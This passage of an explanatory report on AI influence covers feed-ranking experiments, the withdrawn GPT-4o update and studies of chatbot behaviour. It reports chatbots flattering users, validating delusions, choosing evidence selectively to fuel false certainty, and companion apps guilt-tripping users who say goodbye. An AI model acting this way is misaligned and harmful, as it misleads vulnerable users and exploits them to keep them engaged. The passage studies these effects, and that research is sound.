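The degrees are points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The result for the five rankings is the least certain of the positive ones. It was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, and testing more outcomes raises the chance of finding an effect by luck.

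Effects in this field are normally small. Cunningham and colleagues say that changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Even deactivating an account has effects of about this size. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that people who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election reported an improvement in mood of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with people who deactivated it for only one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 people in each group by the rule in the fourth section, although surveying people beforehand reduces the number.

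A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Staff at some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that responses often differ greatly by country, age and amount of use, while others said such differences were rare. Tech Policy Press adds that the 2020 experiments cannot show the long-term effects of divisive content, particularly on vulnerable users, publishers and politicians. If politicians write angrier posts because those posts rank higher, the comparison group sees them too, and an experiment that compares individual users will miss the effect.

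### Why switching the algorithm off did nothing

The results on X suggest another reason for the null results from 2020. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities, more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less favourable to Ukraine's president. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change back. This second group was three times as large as the first and the estimated effect was close to zero, so a small sample does not explain the difference.

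The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people follow. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm left their chronological feed with about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it would otherwise have had. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had changed people when they first used it.

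Most of the persuasive effects in the seventh section faded within months, but a follow list stays in place. It exposes the user to the same accounts every day without the system having to do anything more, and Bob's feed of conspiracy theories kept him converted in much the same way.

One weakness is that participants had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who pick a chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm for reasons the researchers could not measure, although adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

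The finding also complicates research on YouTube. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme channels. Milli and colleagues summarize later studies, which found that viewers often reach such channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so demand may explain much of the viewing. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube. But if recommendations affect whom people subscribe to, as X's algorithm affected whom they follow, counting views from subscriptions as the viewer's own choice understates the algorithm's influence.

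### Russell's claim against the evidence

Russell claims that recommenders learn to make people more predictable, typically by pushing them towards political extremes. This is true of a deployed system only if what it shows users makes them more predictable, that change raises its score, and the system learned to show them that content for that reason.

The experiment on X's algorithm shows that a deployed feed can shift political views, but not quite in the way Russell described. A system that made people predictable by moving them to the nearest extreme should have pushed Democrats to the left. Their views hardly moved, and neither partisanship nor hostility between the parties increased. The algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side, which fits Russell's account better. The study measured opinions, engagement and the accounts people followed, but people can change their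 opinions without becoming easier to predict.

There is also little evidence that more polarized users were worth more to platforms. Piccardi and colleagues found that adding hostile posts made people colder towards the other party but did not significantly change how often they visited, how long they stayed or how much they shared. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general drew more than other posts. Under the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, polarization fell slightly, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and time on Facebook fell by 0.37. If polarized users were much more profitable, use would probably have fallen on all three platforms in the study, though small losses could have gone undetected.

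These results are evidence against a large, quick gain from polarizing people. They don't rule out a small or slow one, because a week is too short for a change in attitude to make up for whatever was lost in producing it, and because rearranging a feed changes both the posts people see and the people themselves. If people in the six-month study used X more, it may have been because they liked the new posts better, and that could have hidden a drop in use caused by their being less polarized.

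A platform could separate the two with Google's method. Twitter's long-running chronological group would have been ideal for this. Twitter could have shown that group and a matching group of ordinary users the same random selection of posts for a few weeks, then trained a separate model on each group to predict its clicks. Ordinary users leave more clicks to learn from, so the two models would need to be trained on equal amounts of data. If the ordinary users' clicks were still easier to predict, that would mean years of ranking had made them more predictable.

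### Strategy or side effect

Even that result would not show that the system had learned to change people. For example, X's algorithm may have shifted users to the right as a side effect of promoting posts that it predicted would get immediate reactions, since conservative activists get many of them. The company may have designed it to favour these activists' posts. Or the algorithm may have favoured them because people who start following activists come back more often. All three would produce the same feed, so an outsider who sees only the feed can't tell which explanation is right.

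Outsiders often can't be sure which system they are studying. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Browser extensions work only on computers, so Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw in the mobile apps. Access to a company's records would not be enough either. In Pandora's records, heavier advertising appeared to lead to fewer subscriptions, but the experiment found the opposite.

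Researchers can retrain a simulated system on users who never change, but a platform can't do this with real users. It could instead train two versions of its ranking system on the same data, rewarding one for the next click and the other for activity over several months, and assign users to them at random. After some months, it would show both groups the same feed, so that any difference in their behaviour came from what they had seen before. If the version with the longer horizon had changed people more, and in a direction that increased their later activity, a learned strategy would explain the change better than a side effect would.

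The system's own predictions would provide another clue to tampering. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the sign of tampering was that the system showed partisan users, but not centrists, posts they would probably ignore. In a real feed, the equivalent would be posts that rank high despite a low predicted chance of a click, shown mainly to people whose later activity they increase. Ordinary experimentation also shows people unpromising posts, but it would do so regardless of how easy those people were to change. To check, a researcher would need the predicted score of every post the system considered, including those it did not show, and a record of which posts it had placed at random.

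## Chatbots in the field

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Outsiders can rarely tell what a deployed system's training rewarded, but OpenAI published two accounts of this case. Journalists later reported how the company chose which version to release.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to ChatGPT added a reward based on these ratings to the company's existing reward signals. The update also changed the model's memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

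Changes that are harmless separately can together make flattery score higher than candor. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.5w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.375. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone raises w to 0.3, and the candid answer still scores higher. Both together raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher.

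OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial users' reaction.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Friday, 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

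*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful. The version that stood out was known inside the company as HH, and four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

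The rollback did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI restored a version from March, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company chose not to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Which conditions the update met

The added reward had a short horizon. People can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so flattery could raise the score without any planning or any change in people's tastes. Language models can flatter before they receive any such training, so the model already had the capacity. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so noise in the ratings offered little protection. OpenAI has not published the size of the bias in its ratings, but it was large enough to change the model's behaviour noticeably once the other signals had lost influence.

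Choosing among the candidate versions involved a longer horizon. Whether someone comes back today depends partly on what happened yesterday, so comparing return rates can favour a version that builds a habit, much as selection among myopic copies did in the simulations. HH had a higher return rate, but that doesn't prove it built a habit, since people may just have enjoyed the flattery each time.

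OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would discourage flattery if people tire of it, and the complaints after the release suggest that some did. But trial users returned more often, so HH showed no drawback on that measure during the trial. Rewarding long-term satisfaction also creates the problem described in the first section, where Alice's assistant earned her lasting satisfaction by changing what satisfied her.

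### Whether people reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond when a model takes their side. They first measured how often models do this. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

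The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as justified in half the conversations and as unjustified in the other half.

| Outcome | Agreeing model compared with disagreeing model |
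|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model | 8–9% higher |
| Intention to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The experiment had no neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The 13 per cent is therefore the gap between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. It does not show how much a company would lose by replacing flattery with tactful correction, like the friendly example in the fourth section. Participants also only stated their intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they came back.

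The result also doesn't show that changing people's views earned the higher ratings. People may have liked the agreement itself and become more certain as a side effect. Influence would be worthwhile in the sense of the break-even horizon only if people who had become surer of themselves rewarded the model more later on.

In another of the experiments, 801 people read a reply to an imagined conflict. The researchers attributed the reply to either a person or an AI system. People trusted the AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply changed their judgments just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people.

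Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers access to aggregated data on people's conversations with Claude. Early results from a team at the University of Oxford, covering April and May 2026, show that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and cheerful users may also prompt warmer replies.

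### Ratings of harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, a Claude model classified the conversations. In a separate check, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. The table gives the rates of severe cases reported in Anthropic's summary of the study.

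| Type | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or society. For software development, the most common use, the rate was below 1 per cent. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

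When Claude distorted someone's beliefs, it most often did so by validating what they already suspected, for example that neighbours or the police were watching them. It rarely had to invent anything. People also tended to ask for what Claude gave them, such as a verdict on a partner or a message to send word for word. This makes it hard to separate serving people from influencing them, because a model can do exactly what someone requests and still leave them in a position they would have rejected beforehand.

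Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations to find out how people felt about such conversations. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when people appeared to have acted on the model's scripts or value judgments, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

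The study did not follow anyone over time, so it can't establish that people enjoy such conversations at the time and regret them later. It identified distorted actions and value judgments partly from expressions of regret, so low ratings in those cases were almost guaranteed. The result for false beliefs is more informative. People who don't realize that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to give it a low rating, which is the same problem as with the assistant that hides its error messages. The study also couldn't show how the same people would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

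The reward models that companies use in training need not share this bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, then had a standard Anthropic reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. The share of disempowering replies changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of what users' own ratings would reward. OpenAI's update, by contrast, added users' ratings as a separate reward.

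### Belief spirals

During long conversations with a chatbot, some people become convinced that they have made a great mathematical discovery or are living in a simulated world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These counts do not show how many would have become ill without a chatbot.

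Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy alone could produce a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user starts out undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and wants to know whether it is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, usually the one they currently find more plausible. The chatbot then reports one of two pieces of evidence. Each piece has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points away from it.

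After each report, a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. They need 12 more misleading reports than correct ones to become 99 per cent sure of the false answer. If the chatbot picks its evidence at random and reports it honestly, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

A fully sycophantic chatbot reports whatever supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. One report makes an undecided user 60 per cent sure, and they are then more likely to state the same opinion again. Five reports in the same direction make them 88 per cent sure. Half of such users end up nearly certain of the false answer, because chance decides which opinion they state first. Even when only a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, spirals into false certainty were significantly more common than with an impartial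 chatbot. A chatbot that made claims at random also misled users, but less often than a sycophantic one, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which real evidence to report. If the user states the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64 per cent of the time, so the chatbot can usually agree without lying. If the user states the true answer, the chatbot has to report misleading evidence only 16 per cent of the time. A user who is more than 71 per cent sure of the falsehood will therefore probably hear evidence that makes them more sure. With ten pieces of evidence to choose from, the chatbot could support the falsehood 99 per cent of the time.

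Warning users also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result about a judge who knows exactly how a prosecutor chooses evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor can order a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the flagged defendants are then guilty, so the judge, reasoning correctly, convicts all of them. That is 60 per cent of all defendants, twice the share who are guilty.

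The simulated chatbot chooses each reply only to validate the user's latest statement, with no plan to persuade. A system that looks only one step ahead can therefore cause a lasting change in belief. The model shows that spirals are possible but does not measure how common they are. Its user gets information about the question only from the chatbot, whereas most people also get evidence that the chatbot did not select, from friends, doctors and newspapers. Someone who has cut off those contacts is more like the simulated user.

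*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If an assistant chooses examples to fit the user's current hypothesis, the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. The average belief across a population may not change at all, because different people become surer of different things, so a study that reported only the average change would miss the effect.

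### Companions and dependence

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, so they have an obvious reason to prolong conversations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit of six such apps, five of which put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. Some made users feel guilty, while others suggested the user would miss something or described physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. They work within a single exchange and require no lasting change in the user. The messages alone do not show whether the tactics emerged in training or designers asked for them.

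Evidence of lasting dependence is weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 183 participants were randomly assigned either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. This is evidence against companions being unusually addictive for the average person. But the participants had not necessarily sought a companion, and a small trial could miss a strong effect on a few of them.

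OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health.

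*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests how dependence could grow. A companion is always available and rarely judges, which encourages people to confide in it, and confiding deepens the relationship. In Anthropic's data, about 1 conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment to the chatbot, and 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance on it. These figures count conversations instead of people and can't show whether the chatbot caused the attachment.

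### Memory, live feedback, agents and advertising

Most of these studies looked at conversations one at a time, but chatbots increasingly have features that connect one conversation to the next.

*Memory* lets a chatbot use what a person said weeks ago. OpenAI has seen it worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In principle, memory increases an optimizer's capacity because it helps identify who is easy to influence, as the notes on vulnerable simulated users did. It also makes gradual influence possible. Memory alone does not lengthen the horizon, because a system gains by preparing for later conversations only if training rewards what happens in them.

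*Training on live feedback* mainly affects noise and bias. OpenAI has documented using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and a large service collects enough of them to detect weak preferences. If each rating covers only one answer, repeated retraining still favours whatever pleases people immediately. Choosing between versions by how often people return, as with HH, could favour one that makes people dependent, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

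*Personal agents*, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, act on a person's behalf. Claims about how they influence their users are still inferences. An agent can change someone's circumstances as well as their beliefs, which gives it more ways to raise its score. People who delegate a task also see less of how the agent did it, so their ratings may depend more on the agent's own report. That would increase feedback bias even if users were no easier to persuade.

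*Advertising* earns a company more when people stay longer or buy something, whereas a monthly subscription brings in the same amount however much a person uses the chatbot, at least until they cancel. If training or A/B tests reward advertising income, they favor chatbots that steer purchases. The search experiments show how strongly the order of options affects what people choose, but none of the chatbot studies above tested a system funded by advertising, so the size of the effect in chatbots is unknown.

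### Objectives and safeguards

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and regards people coming back as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. After the rollback, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, but said it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

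Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October, OpenAI was letting people choose a friendlier personality. The head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A company can reach such a goal by making its chatbot more useful, but flattery or habit can also raise the number of daily users.

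Published measurements of sycophancy lag behind the products. In an earlier version of the study of advice, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 but none of the leading models of late 2026. In its summary of its disempowerment study, Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across model generations without disappearing, but gives no figures. It adds that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It also expects that reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because people would still ask a chatbot to make their decisions for them.
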